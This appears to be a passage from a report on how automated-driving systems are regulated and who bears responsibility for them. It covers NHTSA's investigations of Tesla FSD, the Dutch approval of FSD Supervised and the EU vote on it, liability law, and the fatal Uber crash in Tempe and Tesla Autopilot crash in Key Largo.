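Adding "Supervised" to the name also does not change Tesla's other advertising. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the car has. Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked about texting at the wheel, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video of a driver who makes espresso while the car is moving and sits with legs crossed, away from the pedals. A small-print footnote on Tesla's website tells drivers that they must actively supervise and that the system does not make the car autonomous, but someone who has seen the video may reasonably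 be unsure which to believe.

A plainer name is possible. On its Chinese website, Tesla had already renamed the package "Tesla Assisted Driving" before the California ruling.

### The US investigations into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's defect investigations start with a preliminary evaluation. The agency must then carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Two investigations into FSD concern the driver's chance to intervene.

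NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) mainly concerns cars running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. It describes six crashes in which a car entered a junction against a red light. In at least some of the incidents, the car had stopped completely and then set off again. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

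Tesla says FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it. NHTSA does not dispute that, but it is asking whether unexpected moves by the car "forestall the driver's supervision". A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared travels almost 10 metres in 3.1 seconds, the median take-over time in Eriksson's motorway study. An alert driver could brake sooner, but when the car has stopped properly at a red light, she has no reason to expect that she will need to.

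By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash, and to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation. The answers were due on 19 January 2026. Tesla replied that three large requests in short succession were "unduly burdensome", and that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA granted more time, and a further extension moved the deadline for the crash assessments to 17 April (NHTSA, 2026).

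The other investigation is about glare, fog and dust. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it introduced software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact, too late to help almost any driver.

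Tesla filed its report on the fatal crash in June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began work on an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed, which suggests that it would not have affected the other six. Tesla has also said that a newer technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the glare problem.

| | Traffic violations | Poor visibility |
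|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2025 | October 2024 |
| Cars covered | 2,882,566 | 2,410,002 at first, now 3,203,754 |
| Incidents | 58 at opening, including 14 crashes | 4 crashes at opening, 9 by March 2026 |
| Harm | 23 injuries, no deaths at opening | 1 death, 1 injury |
| Latest known stage | Preliminary evaluation, September 2026 | Engineering analysis since March 2026, with answers due from Tesla in August |

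Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives the larger vehicle count for the visibility investigation. The engineering analysis will examine whether the system can detect its own degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the emails, meeting notes and test records connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document the company had already handed over. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The related records could bear directly on responsibility if they show whether anyone who knew of a weakness also had the power to delay a release.

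Tesla's broader defence is its safety record. According to 新浪网, the company reports more than 10 billion miles driven with FSD by May 2026 and one major crash per 5.3 million miles, which it presents as better than the average human driver. Critics object that many of those miles were on easy roads. The crash rate also measures the car and its supervisor together, so it doesn't count crashes that a driver prevented by braking in time.

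### Who holds the crash data

After a crash, the car's records often establish what the driver and the software were each doing, and they can clear the manufacturer. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a grandmother. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

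But the manufacturer usually controls those records. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, a judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

A manufacturer can also undercount crashes without meaning to. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting, and 新浪网 reports that a separate investigation is examining whether Tesla's crash reports are complete. If crashes were missed, the problem affects the company's own safety management as much as the regulator, since engineers can't correct a risk estimate with crashes they never counted.

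The public sees less than the regulator does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in federal filings and questioned how much anyone can learn from redacted records. To have information withheld, a company gives NHTSA a complete version and a redacted one, marks each item it wants kept secret, and explains why. Tesla therefore has to claim formally that anything it redacts this way is confidential business information.

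Some of the information that companies redact may be commercially sensitive. A rival could learn something from a detailed account of how the software classified an object. A rival would probably gain less from knowing whether a warning sounded or which software version was running, and both matter to other drivers. If a company redacts the version number, an owner can't find out from the public record whether her own car runs the software involved in a fatal crash.

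## What regulators require and whom the law holds responsible

A regulator can keep a car off the road, order changes to it, or hold someone responsible for its errors. How well the regulator uses these powers depends on what it knows about the car before people buy it and on whom the law treats as the driver.

### A driver in control

Most national traffic law is based on two treaties. The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 requires every vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. The Vienna Convention of 1968 repeats both duties and adds that drivers must keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Most European countries have joined the 1968 convention, but the United States belongs only to the 1949 convention.

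Governments have since amended the Vienna Convention twice to allow for automation. An amendment in force since 2016 permits assistance systems that meet UN vehicle rules or that the driver can override or switch off. Another, in force since 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while an automated driving system is driving, as long as the vehicle and its use comply with national law. This removes the legal obstacle but leaves each country to decide who takes over the driver's duties.

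### Before sale or after

Countries also differ in when officials first examine a car. Under *type approval*, the European system, an authority must approve the design of a vehicle or system before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state, and the approval normally holds across the EU. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their parts.

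The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal standards and the regulator, NHTSA, may check later. Those standards mostly cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. A company can therefore certify a car without showing any official how its driving software behaves, and NHTSA may learn about a weakness only from complaints and crash reports.

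Type approval lets officials ask questions while they can still refuse approval, but they examine only one version of the software. UN rules require a manufacturer to go back to the authority if an update affects something the authority approved, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does. One advantage of self-certification is that a regulator investigating cars already on the road has evidence from ordinary drivers, though by then those drivers have been exposed to the risk.

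### Whom the rules put in charge

Four sets of rules give four different people a part in controlling an automated car.

| Rules | Person | That person's job | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Supervising driver | Watch the road throughout and correct the car without waiting for a warning | In force since September 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | User of an automated lane-keeping system | Resume driving after a take-over request | In force since January 2021 |
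| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | User-in-charge | Stay able to drive, and take over when the car asks | Law since May 2024; government target for full operation is the second half of 2027 |
| German law of 2021 on autonomous driving | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres or switch the vehicle off from a distance | In force since July 2021 |

The two UN regulations are technical rules for manufacturers and approval authorities. They set out what a car must do when the person inside it has a certain role, while national law determines who can be prosecuted or sued.

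Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems. The car has to monitor the driver's attention and warn her if it lapses, but she remains responsible for the driving, even at the thousandth stop sign.

Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It requires the car to check that the user is in her seat, belted in and available to drive. After a planned take-over request, the car must normally give her at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h, it travels 278 metres in that time. Most of the drivers in Eriksson's experiments took over within ten seconds, but the slowest took longer.

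British law goes further in relieving the person in the car. Once the scheme is running, prosecutors will not be able to charge a user-in-charge over how the car drives itself. She will still be responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and for the driving once the time allowed for taking over has run out. An *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The government can fine this company or withdraw its authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information. This assigns responsibility well because the company, unlike the user, can change the software.

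German law covers vehicles that need nobody inside, in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The owner must make sure that a human technical supervisor is available. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, and mostly acts when the vehicle reports a problem or proposes a manoeuvre. Someone therefore always has a legal duty, but that person knows little more than what the vehicle transmits.

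None of the last three arrangements helps someone supervising a Level 2 car. This gives manufacturers, who choose a feature's level, a reason to stay at Level 2 even when the car does nearly all the driving. At that level, the customer keeps a driver's legal duties, and the company avoids the obligations that come with telling her she may look away.

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and a Global Technical Regulation that countries such as the United States can write into their own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption. In countries where manufacturers certify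 their own vehicles, adoption changes little until the national regulator acts.

The new rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Nobody could write a track test for every situation such a driver handles, so the manufacturer has to make a reasoned case. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for the technical regulation, it must:

- run a safety management system, which UN News adds must be audited and cover the system's whole life;
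- test the system in simulation, on a track and in real traffic;
- document a safety case that the system can perform the entire driving task safely;
- monitor the vehicles after deployment and report on them.

The vehicle must also store safety-relevant data so that officials can examine it.

This is probably the only workable approach for software that has to cope with open roads. A fixed list of tests would go out of date, and developers could tune a car to pass it. But the company produces most of the evidence, since it builds the simulator, chooses many of the scenarios and collects the road data. An auditor can spot a gap in the company's argument, such as a claim about night driving supported only by daytime tests, but will find it much harder to spot a hazard that nobody at the company thought of or that somebody decided to leave out. The UN rules help with part of this problem by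 setting criteria for how credible the simulations must be. Monitoring also helps, but only if the manufacturer can count its own crashes, which Tesla has had trouble doing.

Type approval has failed in this way before in Europe. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. European authorities had approved those cars. American university researchers exposed the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which required no one's permission. Outsiders would find driving software harder to check, because dangerous errors are rare and the manufacturer holds most of the records.

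Countries that accept another country's approval know even less. When experts discussed the draft in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities applied to those receiving an approval from abroad. According to UNECE, the United Kingdom's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

### The Dutch approval of FSD Supervised

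On 10 April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands, the first approval of its kind in Europe. It is a driver assistance system, so the June rules don't apply to it. Regulation 171 does, but the system could not meet all of the regulation's requirements.

In their presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain the technical difficulty with end-to-end systems. A traditional system senses, plans and acts in separate stages, whereas an end-to-end system uses one large machine-learning model to turn sensor data into driving commands. Engineers can't always hold such a model to a specific limit, and testers can't easily reproduce a test result.

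RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why its technology conflicts with existing rules, describe how it will achieve at least equivalent safety, and present test results that prove it. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, the exemption extends hands-off driving, which existing rules already allowed on motorways, to other roads. It also lets the car adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. Further exemptions cover the end-to-end design itself.

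RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks, on public roads and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe with the system, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. They compared test cars using FSD Supervised with recent Teslas that did not have it. That is a better comparison than the one in Tesla's American publicity, which uses cars that are on average much older than those with the system.

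The comparison depends partly on who supervised the test cars. Traficom says Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland. An employee whose job is to watch for errors will probably catch more of them than an owner on the way home from work, so results from such drivers would make the system look safer than it will be in ordinary use.

RDW reports that by mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By a standard statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in 24 million kilometres could still happen as often as about once every 8 million. Dutch roads see very roughly one death per 200 million vehicle kilometres, so the record suggests that crashes are not frequent but is too short to show much about fatal ones. RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, which is sensible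 given how little experience there is with the system.

**The driver's duty.** The driver doesn't have to hold the wheel, but she must keep her eyes on the road and her hands ready to take over immediately. If she is persistently inattentive, the system warns her and eventually locks her out temporarily. Dutch drivers also have to pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch it on (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). That is more training than most buyers of assistance systems get. The same article describes American owners who defeat the monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

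The Finnish regulator, Traficom, looked closely at whether drivers could supervise the system. It calls monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". Yet Tesla warns in its manual that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres. To correct one, the driver first has to get her hands onto a wheel that may be turning and, on some models, has an unusual shape. Since the system can react faster than she can, she has to anticipate its mistakes. Traficom viewed the system positively overall and noted that the car often made safer decisions than a human driver. But its description shows that the approval relies on the driver to control the risk in situations where she may not have time to do so.

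RDW has not published the evidence for its decision. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe". Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* found that RDW had offered no data for either statement. The article draws on emails from a public-records request, which show that in April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document. The employee said that Tesla could provide no more information until the two had settled the matter. RDW says that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has withheld nothing at Tesla's request.

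Some of the file may well contain trade secrets, but the test scenarios, the pass marks and the rate of driver interventions seem less likely to. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped to draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason why such details could not be public. The Norwegian roads authority, which has seen some of the Dutch data, has told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than that data does.

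**The debate in parliament.** Tesla's safety statistics came up in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, the day after Reuters published *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026). Tesla had claimed that cars using FSD go more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Part of that advantage arose because Tesla counted only crashes that set off its cars' airbags, while the national rate it used for comparison included milder ones. Tesla had sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024.

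Habtamu de Hoop, an opposition member, asked the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, about this. Karremans agreed that one could question the figures but said they had played no part in the approval, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen De Hoop*. De Hoop then asked whether anyone had independently verified RDW's research. Karremans said it had been, because RDW had done it independently. He refused to pause the approval or consult the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, and promised only to look into what parliament could see.

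Karremans reasonably did not want politicians to decide a technical question. But even if RDW was independent of Tesla, parliament had no way to obtain verification from anyone other than RDW. The minister also defended the approval by describing what self-driving transport could do for older people who can no longer drive, although he said in the same answer that these were not yet self-driving cars. FSD still needs a person to supervise it, which someone who can no longer drive cannot do.

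**The European vote.** Member states could recognise the Dutch approval without repeating the work, and Popa reports that the first five to do so did no testing of their own. About a dozen have now recognised it. For the approval to cover the whole EU, at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population, must vote for it in a committee of national representatives. The committee met twice without voting, and the Commission then postponed the third meeting from 1 to 15 December, as Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports.

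The delay has given other countries some influence over the car. The original version let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit, so the car could drive at 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Tesla argued that it needed the margin in case the software misread a sign or other traffic was speeding. Sweden's transport administration urged the committee to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). France objected to the speeding and the weak driver monitoring.

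Tesla gave way on much of this in the autumn. It renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and RDW approved the new name for the car's display and the manual. Tesla also cut the speed margin to 10%, and the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that drivers have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h and that attention warnings come sooner. France said on 4 December that it would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

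Countries that had not granted the approval still obtained real changes to the car because Tesla needed their votes. That is a point in favour of type approval. But Dutch drivers had been free to set a margin of up to 50% since April, while other countries were still arguing about whether it was acceptable.

The vote will affect other manufacturers too, because if the EU authorises the exemption, the Commission has to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take around two years. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that the committee is effectively making policy on hands-off driving in towns and on rural roads in private, with no formal way for outsiders to comment.

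### The American query into the Cybercab

Tesla instead certified for itself that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable federal safety standard, and told NHTSA so. On 3 September 2026 the company began commercial service with a few of these cars in Austin, Texas.

NHTSA opened an audit query the same day to examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification of the cars, which number about 1,000 (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One question is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply. Standards written with human drivers in mind refer to equipment such as mirrors. Under self-certification, a manufacturer that leaves out such equipment makes the initial decision about whether it can ignore the requirement or must ask for an exemption.

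NHTSA's query is not a finding that Tesla did anything wrong, but it does mean that the agency began examining the certification on the day the cars went into service. RDW spent eighteen months on a system that still had a driver behind the wheel. NHTSA has been more open, however, because anyone can read what it is asking Tesla to justify, while Dutch drivers have to take RDW's conclusions on trust.

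### Who pays

The EU is also changing its compensation law. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. The directive expressly treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for defective driving software whether it came with the car or was downloaded later.

The family of the road worker killed in the hypothetical low-sun crash could use these rules if the car was new enough. They would have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that anyone was careless. Under the 1985 directive, which still covers older cars, a manufacturer can argue that a defect appeared only after it put the car on the market. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of safety updates within the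 manufacturer's control.

A claim would also be easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A family could obtain records that Dutch members of parliament have requested without success, but only after a death. The company keeps some defences, and in most cases it can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

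None of this gives the driver more time to brake or the test engineer the authority to delay a launch. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 shows how separate liability and control can be. When an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer has to pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This spares the victim years of argument about software, but the insurer had no say in how the car drove and may know less about it than the driver does.

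Liability can still give a company a reason to prevent crashes, but the strength of that reason depends on how the cost of claims compares with the cost of prevention. Suppose a glare fault in a manufacturer's cameras leads to two claims a year of €2 million each, and better sensors for the whole fleet would cost €50 million a year. A company that considered only its costs would pay the claims and leave the cameras as they are. A regulator that knew about the fault could still order the better sensors.

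## Two fatal crashes followed from driver to regulator

Investigators and courts have examined two American crashes in enough detail to trace control from the driver to the regulator. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, killed a woman standing beside a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. In both cases the driver was paying attention to a phone.

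### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue. The road was dry and lit, and there was no crosswalk there. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. Uber had equipped it with an experimental system meant to drive a mapped route by itself, but during testing an operator in the driver's seat had to supervise the system, much as a Level 2 driver does.

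The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents without assigning blame. Its investigators reconstructed how the software interpreted Herzberg as the car approached.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
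|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between none and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but now partly in the car's lane |
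| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it had no record of her movement, so it treated her as stationary. If a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would move as such objects usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane meant continuing along it. As a result, it did not predict that she would step in front of the car, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

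The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that label might not have helped immediately, because the software didn't account for pedestrians wanting to cross away from a crosswalk. It would have had to keep the label long enough to calculate her direction from her movement.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software identified an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had designed this delay, called *action suppression*, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

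After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay would have made little difference by itself, because Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. The software's failure to recognise that she was crossing during the preceding four seconds mattered more. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

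The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the Volvo system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

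Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. Its pedestrian braking was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. The conflict between the two systems was a real engineering problem, but Uber later solved it by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

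### One operator instead of two

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact.

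The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. The estimate is a range because the car was coming out of a bend when its radar first detected her, and drivers in a bend tend to watch their own lane. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made recording simpler, and told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Uber regarded the second person's work as data collection. Some employees reportedly warned managers that a lone operator would struggle to stay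 alert through hours of monotonous driving.

The change removed a second person who could watch the road, whatever that person's official job was. If two operators each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. A colleague in the next seat would probably also discourage an operator from watching television.

Every car had an inward-facing camera, so Uber could have found out what its operators were doing. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times and received an award for her performance.

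The Uber division that ran the tests employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Teams also shared knowledge poorly. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, while engineers were testing software that didn't expect anyone to do so. Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job would be, according to Streetsblog USA.

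### What Arizona asked for

Arizona required almost nothing of Uber. In 2015 its governor issued an order allowing automated vehicles on the roads as long as someone, inside or outside the vehicle, could direct it if necessary. Another order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing without a person inside to declare in writing that their vehicles met a few conditions. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it submitted nothing. Vasquez was there as a backup for the software, but having an operator in the car also exempted Uber from making a declaration about it.

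The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but it didn't require or evaluate them. Uber published its first one more than seven months after Herzberg's death. NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, which is an awkward division when a person and an experimental computer share the driving.

The people involved had different powers and information. Vasquez's assumption is inferred from her behaviour, and several of the other assumptions are inferred from each party's decisions.

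| Party | What it could do | What it knew | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Brake or steer at any moment | How the system worked, and that people crossed away from crosswalks | The car could manage a familiar route |
| Software engineers | Change the tracking and the braking delay | The system was unfinished and gave false alarms | The operator would deal with emergencies |
| Operations managers | Restore the second operator or check recordings | Some operators used phones | One trained operator would keep watching |
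| Arizona | Demand a safety plan or stop the tests | Very little about how Uber tested | The company and its operator would keep the car safe |
| NHTSA | Seek better safety reports or investigate defects | What developers chose to report | Developers would check themselves and states would supervise drivers |

Most of these assumptions depended on the operator, who apparently relied on the car. The engineers could justify the braking delay by pointing to the operator, and the managers could justify having only one operator by pointing to the simpler tablet. Each decision removed some protection, and the people who made it were counting on protection that others were also reducing. Arizona had no procedure for examining these decisions together.

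Herzberg could have waited, or used the crosswalk 380 feet away. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the NTSB thought drugs might have affected her judgement. Signs nearby prohibited crossing, but the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. A company testing cars in a city had good reason to expect that some people would cross there.

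In 2020 Calvert and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing conditions to this crash and two Tesla crashes, and concluded that none of the cars had been under meaningful human control. All three failed the tracking condition because they didn't brake suitably for something they were about to hit. That is a fair result for Tempe, although the braking delay did track one human reason, the engineers' wish to avoid needless hard braking, at the expense of Herzberg's safety.

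Their doubts about tracing are harder to apply to Vasquez. They question whether the drivers could understand what the system was able to do and how well they themselves could react, but the NTSB found that she was trained and knew how the system worked. She may still have overestimated how safely she could look away.

Of the four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap is absent because several people lack a good excuse. Vasquez chose to watch a show. Managers knew that some operators used phones but still seldom checked. It is hard to identify which managers were to blame because the findings concern the company as a whole, but that doesn't mean that none were. There was no lasting gap in moral accountability either, because Uber supplied its data and investigators could explain what the car did almost to the tenth of a second.

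Active responsibility was missing because nobody at Uber had both the job and the training to ask what would happen if the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system and a distracted operator occurred at the same time. There was also a gap in public accountability. The governor had chosen to admit test vehicles, but officials had never assessed whether Uber's tests were safe, so they had no safety judgment to explain to residents.

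The criminal case dealt with only one of these people. The local prosecutor's office stepped aside because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drink-driving. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety practices, a prosecutor from another county decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

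### Autopilot on the wrong road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving about 100 miles home from work in Boca Raton in a Tesla Model S. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the crash, drawing on a judge's pretrial opinion. McGee was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The two-lane road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. His car went straight through at about 62 mph, where the limit was 45, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, was standing beside it with Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

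Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways with controlled access and no cross traffic. But the car let McGee switch Autopilot on where there was a stop sign ahead. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

The car checked McGee's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel. Some owners fooled this kind of check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. If a driver ignored the warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that speculation, but the judge left the question to the jury.

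Tesla's publicity encouraged more trust than its instructions did. Elon Musk had said that Autopilot was safer than a human driver and that human intervention would soon make the cars less safe. In a 2016 promotional video, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". It later became known that Tesla had staged the footage. Drivers could learn from the instructions that they had to supervise the car, and McGee's car had reminded him many times. But if he followed Tesla's publicity at all, he had also heard the company describe supervision as a formality.

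| Party | What it could do | What it knew | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Brake, steer or leave Autopilot off | The car had repeatedly warned him to pay attention | Apparently, that the car would cope while he reached for his phone |
| Tesla | Restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, watch drivers' eyes or lengthen the lockout | Drivers misused Autopilot, and earlier fatal crashes had raised the same problems | Drivers would follow the instructions and supervise |
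| NHTSA | Investigate and seek a recall | Autopilot had been involved in earlier crashes | The manufacturer would make the system safe and the driver would supervise it |

Benavides and Angulo aren't in the table because they could do nothing. They were standing beside a parked vehicle, off the road.

In Tempe, Uber rarely checked what its operators were doing, whereas McGee's car repeatedly detected that he wasn't supervising. It then let him decide whether to continue, although the strikeout was evidence that he was making that decision badly. Tesla's rule about suitable roads had the same weakness, because it relied on the judgement of the driver whose misuse it was meant to prevent.

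The NTSB had already seen part of the problem. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, it recommended that six makers of Level 2 systems find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, but it can't enforce its recommendations. NHTSA can seek a recall, but it had no safety standard for such systems that Tesla had to meet before selling one.

### The verdict and the appeal

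Benavides's family and Angulo sued McGee and Tesla, and McGee settled. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami valued the harm at about $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal reports that Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages for them to share, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

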